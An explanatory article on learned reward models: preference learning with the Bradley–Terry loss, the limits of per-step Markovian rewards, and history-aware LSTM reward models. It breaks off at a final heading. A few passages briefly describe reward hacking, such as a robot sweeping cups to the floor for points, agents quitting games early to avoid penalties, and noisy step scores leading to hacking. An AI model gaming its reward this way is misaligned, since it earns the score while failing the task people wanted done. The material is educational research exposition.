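# Reward models that read whole trajectories and start from pre-trained networks

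## What is a learned reward model, and what does it read?

A learned reward model is a neural network that scores the behaviour of an artificial agent. People or an automatic checker first judge samples of the behaviour, and the network learns to predict those judgements. Developers then train the agent to score higher. They use reward models when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it, as with a robot doing housework or a chatbot answering an open question.

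The builder of a learned reward model has to decide how much of the behaviour the network reads before scoring it, and what training the network has had before it receives the first judgement. The simplest design looks at one moment at a time and starts from random numbers. A builder can instead let the network read a whole attempt, or start from a network already trained on a large amount of other data. Explaining either choice requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards.

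### A robot, a table and a reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table as an example of a task whose reward function is hard to write. If a robot arm does the cleaning, the *state* at each moment includes its joint angles and the positions of the cloth, the cups and the spill. The arm takes an *action*, such as a small movement of each joint, and the state changes. Often the robot has only an *observation*, such as a camera image, which shows part of the state. The *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose its actions, and in practice it is usually a neural network. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states (or observations) and actions in one attempt, from start to finish. A *prefix* is the part of a trajectory from its start up to some moment, and a *segment*, or clip, is any unbroken stretch of a trajectory.

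A *reward* is a number attached to a step. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, which Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write as

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h),$$

where $\tau$ is the trajectory, $H$ its number of steps, and $s_h$ and $a_h$ the state and action at step $h$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the arm earns a single reward of 1 on its third step and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the return is $0.9^2 = 0.81$. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest return on average.

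In the traditional set-up an engineer writes the reward function by hand, which is difficult for a task like cleaning the table. The program that computes the reward has to detect whether the table is clean, and that may take extra equipment. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) mentions thermal cameras, accelerometers and motion trackers that earlier projects installed for such purposes. The engineer also has to combine several aims (clean, fast, nothing broken) into one number. A reward given only at the end leaves the agent little to learn from, but if the engineer rewards intermediate steps, the agent may collect those points and skip the task. For example, an arm that earns a point for every object leaving the table can score highly by sweeping the cups onto the floor. Researchers call this reward hacking. Kaufmann and colleagues list real cases, including agents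 that quit a game early to avoid its penalties.

One way around the problem is to have a person demonstrate the task and an algorithm infer the reward from the demonstration. But this needs someone who can perform the task well, which takes more skill than judging whether it was done well. Kaufmann and colleagues also note that the resulting agents struggle to outperform the demonstrator.

### Learning the reward from comparisons

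Christiano and colleagues built a system in which three processes ran side by side. The agent produced trajectories and used the current reward model to improve its policy. The system picked pairs of clips from those trajectories, each one to two seconds long, and showed them to a person, who said which was better, that they were equally good, or that they couldn't be compared. The reward model trained on all the answers collected so far. Contractors took three to five seconds on an average comparison, and each experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The team used 700 comparisons for each simulated robot task.

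An answer of this kind is a *preference label*. Labellers are asked which clip is better, instead of for a mark out of ten, because people find relative judgements easier and make them with less variance, according to experiments cited by Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) in *Reward Learning with Trees*. This is partly because they do not have to hold an absolute scale in memory. But each label carries little information, and Kaufmann and colleagues add that comparisons work poorly when the two attempts began from very different situations.

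To get from labels to numbers, most researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula of 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one item beats the other. Chess ratings work in a similar way. For two clips $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, with $\hat{r}$ for the reward that the network computes from an observation $o_t$ and an action $a_t$,

$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^2_t, a^2_t)}.$$

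If the rewards in the first clip sum to 3 and those in the second to 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is $e^3 / (e^3 + e^1) \approx 20.1 / 22.8$, or about 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the sums, so sums of 103 and 101 would also give 0.88. Because the labels don't determine where zero lies on the reward scale, Christiano and colleagues rescaled the network's output to an average of zero and a constant spread before training the agent on it.

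Training then makes the predictions agree with the labels. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss: for every comparison, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the person actually chose. In symbols,

$$\text{loss}(\hat{r}) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)} \Big( \mu(1)\log \hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu(2)\log \hat{P}[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \Big),$$

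where $\mu(1)$ is 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if the second, and one half for a tie, and $\mu(2)$ is the remainder. With the sums of 3 and 1, a label in favour of the first clip costs about 0.13 and a label in favour of the second about 2.13. The correction to the difference between the sums is proportional to the gap between prediction and label, so the surprising label (a gap of 0.88) pushes about seven times as hard as the expected one (a gap of 0.12).

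This push falls equally on every step of a clip, because the formula uses only the sum of the steps' rewards. If a clip shows a good wipe followed by a toppled cup and the person rejects it, the wipe loses as much reward as the topple. Over many clips, the network learns to reward good wipes more than toppled cups, because good wipes also appear in clips that people like and toppled cups seldom do. The network can therefore learn a reward for each step even though nobody labelled individual steps.

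People also make mistakes, so the formula needs to allow for them. Bewley and colleagues divide the difference in returns by a temperature. For returns of 3 and 1, a temperature of 2 gives a probability of 0.73, and a temperature of 0.5 gives 0.98. Christiano and colleagues instead assume that one answer in ten is random, which lowers the original 0.88 to 0.84 and caps all predictions at 0.95.

### The assumption inside the sum

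The formula assumes that a person watching a clip gives each step a value that depends on that step alone, adds the values up with equal weight, and prefers the larger total, with some noise. Kim and colleagues separate this into two assumptions. The first is that the reward is *Markovian*, meaning it depends only on the current state and action, and the second is that every step counts equally. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that leaving out the discount factor treats the person as indifferent to when things happen within a clip. In another footnote, they suggest that where the agent sees only part of the state, the reward could depend on the whole sequence of observations and be computed by a recurrent network (one that carries a memory from step to step). For the Atari video games, they gave the reward model a short history, the last four observations.

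The assumption seems fairly harmless for clips of a second or two, but less plausible for a whole table-cleaning session. Kim and colleagues point out that people watch a clip in order, so early events affect how they judge later ones, and that people give striking moments more weight than dull ones. Some tasks also can't be described by any reward computed from the current state and action, unless the state includes a record of the past.

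Another doubt is whether people judge trajectories by their total reward. Kaufmann and colleagues describe work by Knox and colleagues, who found cases in which no number of labels based on total reward can identify the reward function. Knox and colleagues proposed modelling the labeller as judging by *regret*, meaning how far each action falls short of the best one available. But computing regret requires the best policy, which the training was supposed to find.

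The independent per-step sum has remained in use mainly because it gives a reward for each state and action, which any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can use. In 2023 Kaufmann and colleagues wrote that most work still relied on it, and named only a handful of exceptions, including *Preference Transformer*. The Bradley–Terry loss does not depend on the sum, and some fields now use the loss without it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, list the loss as a standard choice for language models, where each of the two numbers in the formula is often a single score for a complete answer.

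### Input, output and label

Phrases like "trajectory-level reward" are confusing because they can refer to the network's input, its output, or what the labeller judged. A builder can choose these more or less separately.

The network can read one step, a prefix, or the whole trajectory, and it can output a reward for each step or one score for the whole trajectory. The labels can attach to single steps, clips, whole trajectories, or moments within one trajectory. For labels on moments, Kaufmann and colleagues describe *reward sketching*, in which a person watches a recording and draws a curve of how well things are going. They also note that judging a long stretch gives the person more context but doesn't show which part led to the judgment, while step labels are easier for the network to learn from but tedious for people to supply.

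None of the three determines the other two. Bewley and colleagues collected preferences between whole trajectories but learned a reward model that reads one step at a time, using a decision tree instead of a neural network. They first estimated a return for each trajectory from the comparisons, then spread the returns over the steps, so that kinds of steps that were common in preferred trajectories received higher rewards. Kim and colleagues collected preferences between segments, and their network outputs a reward for each step that depends on everything in the segment up to that step.

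In work on language models, the trajectory is the text of an answer, and the steps are the stages of its reasoning. Liu and colleagues distinguish two families. An *outcome reward model* reads the problem and the complete answer and gives one score, $r = R_\theta(p, \tau)$, where $p$ is the problem and $\theta$ is the network's weights. A *process reward model* gives each reasoning step a score, $r_i = R_\theta(p, \tau_{1:i-1}, \tau_i)$, and reads the earlier steps as well as the current one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the total process reward as a sum of these scores. Christiano's formula also adds up rewards for each step, but here the score for a step can depend on the steps before it.

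| Example | What the model reads | What it puts out | What the labels attach to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, simulated robots | one step | a reward per step | pairs of short clips |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari games | the last four observations | a reward per step | pairs of short clips |
| Bewley and colleagues | one step | a reward per step | pairs of whole trajectories |
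| Kim and colleagues | a prefix of the segment | a reward per step | pairs of segments |
| Outcome reward model (Liu and colleagues) | the whole answer | one score | whole answers |
| Process reward model (Liu and colleagues) | the answer so far | a score per step | usually single steps |

The training loss depends on the form of the labels. Liu and colleagues explain that the model trains as a classifier with a cross-entropy loss if each answer is marked right or wrong, with the Bradley–Terry loss if the labels are preferences, and with the squared error between score and rating if they are ratings. Labels for individual steps can record either whether a step is correct or how likely it is to lead to a correct final answer. A correct line of algebra that leads towards a dead end would score well on the first measure and badly on the second.

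The comparisons that Liu and colleagues collected don't show that one family works better in general. Process reward models are often better at picking the best of several answers or guiding a search through a multi-step problem. Their advantage is less clear when the score is used to train the policy, and noisy step scores can lead to severe reward hacking.

### Starting from a network that has already learned something

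A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called *weights*. Training from scratch starts with random weights and gradually changes them to reduce a loss. *Pre-training* does this first on a large, general dataset, often with a task that needs no human labels, such as predicting the next word of a text. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller set of examples for a specific task. To make a reward model, the builder takes a pre-trained network, typically adds a small output layer that produces one number, and fine-tunes it on the judgements.

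Starting from a pre-trained network is useful because human judgements are scarce. A randomly initialised network that receives camera images of a table must learn from a few hundred comparisons both what a cup looks like and that people dislike broken ones. Pre-training can teach it what a cup looks like, and perhaps something about what people prefer. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of a language model that learns to complete a sentence about a man called Frank, who is angry because his vacuum robot broke a vase. By learning to predict such sentences, the model also learns that people don't want their vases broken, though nobody set out to teach it a preference.

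The starting network does not have to be pre-trained on text. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a control project in which Abramson and colleagues trained a policy partly by imitating demonstrations, then added a layer to the same network to predict reward. Askell and colleagues added a stage between general pre-training and training on the real labels, in which they trained their language model on rough preferences from the internet, including Wikipedia edits that other editors had reversed and ratings of Reddit comments.

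Random weights also make a new network reward some behaviours more than others for no reason, and a policy that trains on these early rewards will learn to favour whichever behaviours happened to score higher. Verma and Kambhampati, whom Kaufmann and colleagues also cite, dealt with this by first training the reward model to give nearly the same reward to everything in an initial batch of trajectories. This pre-training removes the arbitrary differences but adds no knowledge of cups or people.

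## What can a judgement of a whole trajectory capture that per-step rewards miss?

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of three squares. The left square has a key, the middle is empty, and the right has a treasure chest that opens only if the robot already holds the key. The state records only the robot's position. In trajectory A, the robot visits left, middle and right, and opens the chest. In trajectory B, it visits right, middle and left, and finishes with the key but no treasure. Anyone who watches both will prefer A.

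No reward computed from position alone can reproduce that preference. Let the three squares pay $k$, $m$ and $t$, whatever those numbers are. Without discounting, the returns are

$$R(A) = k + m + t, \qquad R(B) = t + m + k,$$

which are equal. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives A a probability of exactly one half, and no number of further labels will change it. Discounting can break the tie, but for a bad reason. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the difference between the returns is $0.19(k - t)$, so A comes out ahead only if the key square pays more than the treasure square. If the key pays 2, the treasure 1 and the middle nothing, the robot earns most by standing on the key. Rewarding movements as well as positions doesn't help much either. A reward for stepping right from the middle would separate A from B, but it would pay just as much to a robot that started in the middle and reached the chest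 with no key.

Per-step rewards can separate the two trajectories if the state also includes a flag for whether the robot has the key. Trajectory A becomes (left, key), (middle, key), (right, key), and B becomes (right, no key), (middle, no key), (left, key). A reward of 1 for (right, key) and 0 for everything else gives A a return of 1 and B a return of 0. The problem was that the original state lacked a fact about the past, which a person watching the recording remembers, and not that per-step rewards were added up. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) used a two-dimensional version of this task to test reward models with a memory.

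### Moving the history into the state

The idea of repairing the state is older than learned reward models. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) considers a robot that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody asked for it within the last few steps. The robot's movements depend only on the current state, but the reward depends on the history. Standard methods for finding a good policy assume that the current state contains everything relevant. If the state doesn't record whether a request is outstanding, the policy can't respond to one. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019), the agent will probably learn either to always make coffee or to never make it, depending on how often people ask and how much coffee costs to make.

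Bacchus and colleagues wrote such rewards in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "previously", "at some time in the past" and "since". Each formula has its own reward, and at each step the agent receives the rewards of all the formulas that are true given what has happened so far. For example, three formulas can each give a reward of 1, the first for coffee that arrives one step after a request, the second for coffee within two steps, and the third for coffee within three. The total reward is then 3 for coffee after one step, 2 after two steps and 1 after three. A formula for "coffee within three steps of a request" would also reward a second cup delivered in that time, so Bacchus and colleagues add the condition that no earlier delivery has happened since the request.

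Their algorithm then builds a larger set of states in which the same rewards depend only on the current state. It starts from each rewarded formula and works out what must have been true one step earlier for the formula to hold now, then what must have been true one step before that. These facts become labels on the states. Suppose the agent earns a reward whenever $Q$ is true now and $P$ was true two steps ago. If $P$ and $Q$ are the only propositions, there are four original states. In the two where $Q$ is false, no reward is due now, so the label only has to record whether $P$ held one step ago, which matters for the reward at the next step. In the two where $Q$ is true, the label also has to record whether $P$ held two steps ago. The total is $2 \times 2 + 2 \times 4 = 12$ expanded states. Bacchus and colleagues proved that an optimal policy for the expanded problem is also optimal for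 the original one.

Recording the past in the state increases the number of states. A reward for "$P$ was true exactly $n$ steps ago" requires a record of $P$ at each of the last $n$ steps, which gives $2^n$ different labels, or 1,024 for ten steps and more than a million for twenty. Many rewards need far less, so the record should hold only the part of the past that matters to the reward. For example, "the robot has picked up the key at some time" takes one bit, however long the trajectory runs.

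A later version of the idea is the *reward machine*, an automaton that changes its internal state when certain events occur and assigns rewards accordingly. The key task needs two states, one for "no key yet" and one for "has key". *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that reward machines cannot express conditions on infinite sequences, whereas linear temporal logic can. "Keep returning to the charger forever" is such a condition. This limit hardly matters for a reward model trained on human judgements, because the recordings people judge are all finite.

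*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* adds that enlarging the state works in all but pathological cases. But somebody has to know which information to add, and Early and colleagues point out that the builder usually doesn't know this in advance. An engineer who writes "coffee after a request" as a formula has already named the relevant event, while a person who only says that one trajectory is better than another has not.

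### Tasks that no per-step reward can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines what per-step rewards can express when the designer cannot change the states. It covers three ways to specify what an agent should do: naming a set of acceptable policies, ranking policies, or ranking trajectories. Both rankings may be partial, with some pairs left unranked. A per-step reward expresses a ranking if the returns it produces put the policies or trajectories in the same order. It expresses a set of acceptable policies if all of them are optimal and every other policy does worse. The main theorem is that, for each of the three, there are tasks and environments for which no per-step reward succeeds.

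Their proof uses a tiny environment with two states and two actions. In household terms, a robot waters either the fern or the palm in the morning, and again either the fern or the palm in the evening. Each plant should get water once. The state records only the time of day. Let the morning rewards be $f_1$ for the fern and $p_1$ for the palm, and the evening rewards $f_2$ and $p_2$. The four possible days have these returns:

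| Morning, evening | Return | Wanted? |
|---|---|---|
| fern, palm | $f_1 + \gamma p_2$ | yes |
| palm, fern | $p_1 + \gamma f_2$ | yes |
| fern, fern | $f_1 + \gamma f_2$ | no |
| palm, palm | $p_1 + \gamma p_2$ | no |

The returns of the two good days add up to $f_1 + p_1 + \gamma(f_2 + p_2)$, and so do those of the two bad days. If each good day had a higher return than each bad day, the good days would have the larger total, so no choice of rewards can rank both good days above both bad days. Unlike the tie between A and B in the corridor, this conflict exists for any discount factor. It also arises for policies, because rewards that make both "fern then palm" and "palm then fern" optimal make the two bad policies optimal as well. Memory again solves the problem, because if the evening state includes the plant that the robot watered in the morning, the reward can be higher for watering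 the other one.

Another example is an agent on a grid that may choose any direction but must then always move that way. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, but no reward based on grid position and action makes exactly those four the best. A reward that makes "left" as good as "up" on every square also makes mixing the two just as good.

Abel and colleagues tested how often per-step rewards fail in this way, using small environments, most with four states and three actions. For each setting they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and used linear programming to check whether any per-step reward fitted each set. In nearly all settings, some sets had no such reward, and the share with one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The failures are therefore not confined to hand-built examples. The results are weaker evidence of how often they occur in practice,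 because the tasks people want are not random sets of policies.

Whether per-step rewards miss anything also depends on how a task is defined. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that if a task is one desired policy, with a fixed action for each state, a per-step reward can always make that policy optimal. But they prefer to define a task as a ranking of all policies, because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best one. A reward that ranks the best policy first but misranks the others can still steer training towards a bad result.

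### Several aims, risk, and what the agent could have done

Skalse and Abate examined three classes of tasks, with each task defined as a ranking. In *multi-objective* tasks, the agent has several reward functions and a rule for trading them off. They proved that a single per-step reward can replace these functions only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. A single reward therefore can't capture a strict order of priority, such as safety first and speed only as a tie-breaker, except in degenerate cases. It also can't capture the goals of maximising whichever objective is doing worst, maximising the number of objectives that reach a threshold, or maximising one objective while keeping another above a threshold.

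In *risk-sensitive* tasks, the spread of outcomes matters as well as their average. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that always earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, but a cautious designer might prefer the certain 5. Economists usually model such caution by passing the outcome through a function that flattens out as it rises. With a square root, the safe policy scores higher, at $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ compared with $0.5 \times \sqrt{11} \approx 1.66$ for the gamble.

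Skalse and Abate showed that when the discount factor is at least 0.5, which covers almost all practical work, it is generally impossible to find a new per-step reward whose return is the square root of the old return. If two per-step rewards rank every conceivable trajectory in the same order, one return is the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. This rescaling leaves the attitude to risk unchanged. The square root is difficult to express as a per-step reward because the value of a step depends on what the agent has already earned. Without discounting, for example, a step that adds 5 raises the square root by 1 if the total was 4, but by 2.24 if it was 0.

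Skalse and Abate discuss an exception to the theorem. In a tree-shaped environment, only one route leads to each state, so the current state reveals the whole past and a per-step reward can produce any transformation of the return. They don't think this helps much, because the designer would have to know the environment in detail and the reward would stop working in a different one.

Skalse and Abate call the last class *modal* tasks, which refer to what is possible. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent need not return, but it must keep the option. In any one environment, a designer can list the states from which the agent can't return and penalise it for entering them. But no single reward expresses the instruction across all environments, because the list changes with the layout. Modal tasks can also be useful in practice, since a robot trained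 in a simulator to avoid states from which an accident is possible may cope better with the simulator's errors than one trained only to avoid accidents.

### What a trajectory score rescues

A trajectory score removes the restriction that the total must come from separate steps. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, define this kind of objective as

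$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}[f(\xi)],$$

where $\xi$ is a trajectory produced by policy $\pi$, $f$ is any function that assigns a number to a trajectory, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the trajectories the policy produces. For trajectories that end, a history-dependent reward can do the same job by paying nothing until the last step and then paying $f(\xi)$.

The function $f$ can handle the corridor and the plants by being 1 for a good trajectory and 0 for a bad one. It can also handle the square root, since it can equal the square root of the return. Per-step rewards with memory would again have been enough. If the state includes the running total, each step's reward can be the square root of the total after the step minus the square root of the total before it. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the square root of the final total. However, the running total may take a great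 many values, so storing it can require more memory than the one bit needed for the key.

A reward model that can express caution can't necessarily learn it from comparisons of single trajectories. A person will put 11 above 5 and 5 above 0 whether or not they like to gamble, and the square root preserves that order. The gaps between scores do affect the probabilities in the Bradley–Terry model, but those probabilities describe how consistently people answer, not how much risk they would accept. To learn people's attitude to risk, the builder needs other information, such as comparisons between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble.

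Even an unrestricted $f$ cannot capture some goals. For example, a robot might go through a door that locks behind it in one building but not in another, otherwise identical building, and never try to come back. If nothing in its observations reveals the lock, the two trajectories are identical and must receive the same score, although the robot lost its way back in only one of them. A judge could tell them apart if a camera recorded the latch, but then the trajectories would differ. Similarly, in one of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples, two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches, so their trajectories are the same and no judgement of trajectories can separate them.

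Goals defined on averages over many trajectories can also fail. Suppose a delivery robot can serve only one of two hospital wards in each run, and the designer wants the worse-served ward to receive as many deliveries as possible on average. Always serving the east ward leaves the west with nothing, and the reverse is equally bad. Tossing a coin before each run gives each ward half a delivery per run, which is the best policy. But the trajectory score of the coin-tossing policy is

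$$\tfrac{1}{2} f(\text{east}) + \tfrac{1}{2} f(\text{west}),$$

and an average of two numbers cannot be higher than both. Whatever $f$ is, at least one of the unfair policies scores as well as the fair one. The unfairness lies in the pattern across runs, and somebody who judges one run at a time never sees it. (A weighted sum of the two averages would have caused no problem, because a trajectory score can add up the same weighted amounts within each run.) In their definitions, Subramani and colleagues keep the two kinds of goal apart: one averages a function of the trajectory, and the other applies a function to the averages.

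A reward that can depend on the whole trajectory can express more than per-step rewards, but it can also be harder to learn and optimise. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating an objective and describe arbitrary functions of trajectories as generally intractable to optimise. They conclude that no approach they examined is both dominantly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. Abel and colleagues had earlier studied per-step rewards partly because the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length that a general history-dependent reward may not be reasonable to learn. A reward model that reads the whole trajectory therefore depends on regularities in which parts of the history matter, for example that the reward depends on one bit about the key and not on the robot's exact path to it.

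### Why people's judgements depend on the order of events

In the examples so far, the history matters because of the task. People's judgements can also depend on history because of how they remember what they have watched. Early and colleagues draw on psychological work by Daniel Kahneman and others, which found that people looking back on an experience give extra weight to its most intense moment and its end, rather than adding up how good each moment was. This pattern is known as the *peak-end rule*.

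A simple version of the rule averages the best moment and the last one. Suppose a person watching a robot clean would rate five successive minutes 6, 6, 6, 6 and 6 in one session and 3, 3, 9, 3 and 8 in another. The steady session has the higher sum, 30 against 26, but under the peak-end rule it scores 6 and the uneven session scores 8.5, which reverses the preference. If the last two minutes of the uneven session are swapped, the sum stays at 26 but the peak-end score falls to 6. This is an *order effect*, a change in judgement caused only by the order of the moments. A reward model that sums independent steps, with only the five ratings as input, can still rank the uneven session higher by giving high ratings disproportionately large rewards. Rewards of 0, 1, 3 and 5 for ratings of 3, 6, 8 and 9 give the steady session 5 and the uneven one 8. But the model cannot reproduce the order effect,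 because swapping two minutes leaves every such sum unchanged.

Early and colleagues mention other reasons of this sort. What happened earlier in the day may affect a person's mood and their opinion of the dinner a robot assistant chooses. People may also judge what they have seen partly by what they expect to happen next. Abel and colleagues cite experiments by MacGlashan and colleagues in which people's rewards to an agent tended to depend on its whole policy, not just its current state. If so, even a full recording of one attempt may leave out part of what the trainer was responding to.

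An agent shouldn't necessarily be trained to satisfy all these tendencies. A holiday-planning agent that learns the peak-end rule from customers' star ratings could spend the budget on one spectacular day and a pleasant last evening, and neglect the rest of the week. In a footnote, Early and colleagues ask whether the agent should maximise the judgement with or without the bias, but leave the question to others. They argue that the reward model should represent the bias in either case. A designer who wants to remove the bias must first know what it is, and a model that can't represent it separately will include its effects in the rewards for individual steps.

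A designer can't tell from the labels alone whether preferences depend on history because of the task or because of the evaluator. Early and colleagues note that it makes no mathematical difference whether the hidden information is in the environment or in the evaluator's mind. A chest that opens only after the key is collected and a viewer who forgets the beginning can both produce preferences that change with the order of events, and a model that fits one well can also fit the other. To tell them apart, the designer needs other evidence, such as ratings that people gave moment by moment or knowledge of which tasks must be done in order.

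## How can a reward model keep track of what happened earlier?

In the corridor, one extra bit in the state solved the problem, but somebody had to know that the key mattered. Early and colleagues wanted the reward model to learn what to record, using only scores for whole trajectories. They assumed that the judge watches a trajectory in order and carries some *hidden state* $h$ from each step to the next. The score for a trajectory $\xi$ of $T$ steps is then

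$$G(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t),$$

where $\delta$ is the rule that updates the hidden state at every step, just before the reward $R$.

In the corridor, $h$ is the flag for the key. It starts at 0, and the update rule changes it to 1 when the robot stands on the left square and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The score is still a sum over steps, as in Christiano's formula, but each reward can depend on earlier steps through $h$.

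The formula's one restriction is that $h$ may depend on the past but may not affect what happens next in the environment. For example, a key can make the treasure valuable, but it can't also unlock a door, because the robot's next position would then depend on something missing from the state.

The training labels in these experiments were numbers, one for the return of each trajectory, and not comparisons. The model predicts a return $G'(\xi)$ with the same formula, using a learned reward $R'$, a learned update rule $\delta'$ and a learned starting value $h'_0$. Training adjusts all three to minimise the squared error over the $N$ trajectories in the training set:

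$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big( G'(\xi_i) - G(\xi_i) \big)^2.$$

If a trajectory's label is 20 and the predicted rewards add up to 14, that trajectory contributes 36 to the loss.

### Labelled bags, unlabelled items

Early and colleagues recognised this as a problem in *multiple instance learning*, a branch of machine learning in which only collections of items, called bags, have labels. For example, a pathologist may mark a microscope slide as cancerous without marking which patches of tissue are cancerous, and an algorithm has to infer the patches from many such slides. In reward modelling, the trajectory is the bag, its steps are the items and the return is the bag's label. The network never sees the true reward for a step during training, but in a simulation the researchers can check its estimates against the true rewards afterwards.

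The inference is possible because different bags combine the items differently. Suppose two robots each spend 20 steps on a treasure that gives a reward of 1 per step to a robot with the key. The first robot has the key and gets a return of 20, while the second has no key and gets 0. If a network without memory rewards only the treasure steps, it must predict the same return for both, and its best prediction, 10, is off by 10 each time. It can reduce this error by also rewarding steps in the key zone, where only the first robot went, but then it predicts too high a return for robots that fetch the key and never reach the treasure. A network with a memory can fit all three cases.

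The simplest methods in multiple instance learning treat the bag as unordered and its items as independent, which would bring back the assumption Early and colleagues wanted to drop. They also rejected transformers, which relate the items to each other directly, because a transformer has no explicit hidden state that moves forward in time. They chose *long short-term memory* (LSTM), a recurrent network whose memory is a list of numbers. At each step, learned gates control how much of the old list stays and how much of the new input enters. The list serves as $h$ and the gates as $\delta$.

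### Four ways to build the network

Early and colleagues compared four networks. Each begins with a feature extractor, which turns a step into a list of features, and ends with a *head*, a few layers that output a number.

The baseline has no memory. Its head reads the features of one step and outputs a reward, and the sum of these rewards is the predicted return. This is the standard design, and it shows how much ignoring history hurts performance.

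The next network, which already existed in multiple instance learning, runs an LSTM over the whole trajectory and lets the head turn the final hidden state into a single prediction of the return. It can take history into account, but it outputs no rewards for steps. Early and colleagues recovered them by subtraction. They applied the head to the hidden state after every step, which gives a running score $g_t$, and defined the reward as

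$$r_t = g_t - g_{t-1}, \qquad g_0 = 0.$$

Each reward is the change in a running score that starts at zero, so scores of 0, 0 and 1 give rewards of 0, 0 and 1. These rewards always add up to the final score, whatever the earlier scores are. Scores of 5, −3 and 1, for example, give rewards of 5, −8 and 4, which also add up to 1. Because the loss depends only on the final score, training doesn't correct the earlier ones.

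To fix this, Early and colleagues made the head of their first new network output a reward at every step. The network adds up these rewards during training, so training on the error in the predicted return now corrects them directly. But the head's only input is still the hidden state, which consisted of two numbers in the main experiments. Those numbers had to describe both the current step and everything relevant before it.

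The last version adds a *skip connection*, which passes the features of the current step directly to the head alongside the hidden state, so the hidden state can specialise in information about earlier steps. In the largest task, the head receives 64 numbers about the current step and two from the hidden state.

### Results on five tasks

Four of the tasks take place in a square room, where the robot has 100 steps and the state contains only its position. In *Timer*, a treasure zone gives a reward of −1 per step for the first 50 steps and +1 per step after that. In *Moving*, the treasure zone slides left and right. In *Key*, the treasure zone gives a reward only after the robot has visited a key zone. *Charger* replaces the key zone with a charging zone that adds 0.02 to the robot's charge per step, up to 1. The reward for each step in the treasure zone equals the current charge. The fifth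 task modifies *Lunar Lander*, a standard spacecraft simulation. The craft has to spend 50 steps on the landing pad, then take off and hover.

For each task in the room, Early and colleagues generated 5,000 trajectories from random actions, filtered them for variety and labelled them with the true return. The table gives the mean squared error in predicting the return of test trajectories.

| Task | No memory | LSTM, one final score | LSTM, reward per step | LSTM, reward per step and skip connection |
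|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | 130.8 | 3.151 | 7.313 | 0.605 |
| Moving | 22.24 | 13.04 | 11.13 | 5.307 |
| Key | 7.764 | 0.360 | 0.488 | 0.391 |
| Charger | 7.783 | 0.689 | 0.628 | 0.125 |
| Lunar Lander (returns divided by 100) | 2.297 | 0.416 | 1.223 | 0.501 |

Memory reduced the error on every task. On the Key task, the error fell from 7.764 to between 0.36 and 0.49. A preliminary test suggests that the improvement came from the memory itself and not just from the larger network. In that test, the network without memory worked when each item in a bag showed whether a switch was on or off, but failed when the items showed only presses of a button that flipped the switch.

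The errors in single-step rewards show why the head's output matters. The LSTM with one final score predicted returns on Key best, but its error per step was 0.010, hardly better than the 0.011 of the network with no memory. The two networks that output a reward per step had errors of 0.002 and 0.001. On Timer, the subtraction method had a mean squared error of 101.8 per step, a typical error of about 10, although the true reward is always −1, 0 or 1. The network with the skip connection had an error of 0.073.

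A hidden state of two numbers can also be plotted. On Key, the hidden states with and without the key formed separate groups. For Charger, Early and colleagues wrote test trajectories by hand to see whether the model had learned the trade-off between charging for longer and collecting for longer. A robot that left the charger too early earned a true return of 33.6, one that stayed too long earned 30.0, and one that left at the best time earned 44.2. The learned rewards reproduced the point at which further charging starts to lower the return.

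Training was less reliable on Lunar Lander, where some runs got stuck at a return error of about 2.1. The stuck networks predicted many negative rewards, though the task has none. Training on only the total reward allows this, because 10 and −3 add up to 7 just as 4 and 3 do. Early and colleagues changed the output layer to discourage negative rewards, which helped, but some runs still got stuck. The Lunar Lander figures in the table average only the best five of ten runs, chosen by their error per step. Someone with only trajectory scores could not measure error per step, but could still discard runs whose return error stayed near 2.1.

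### Giving the agent the same memory

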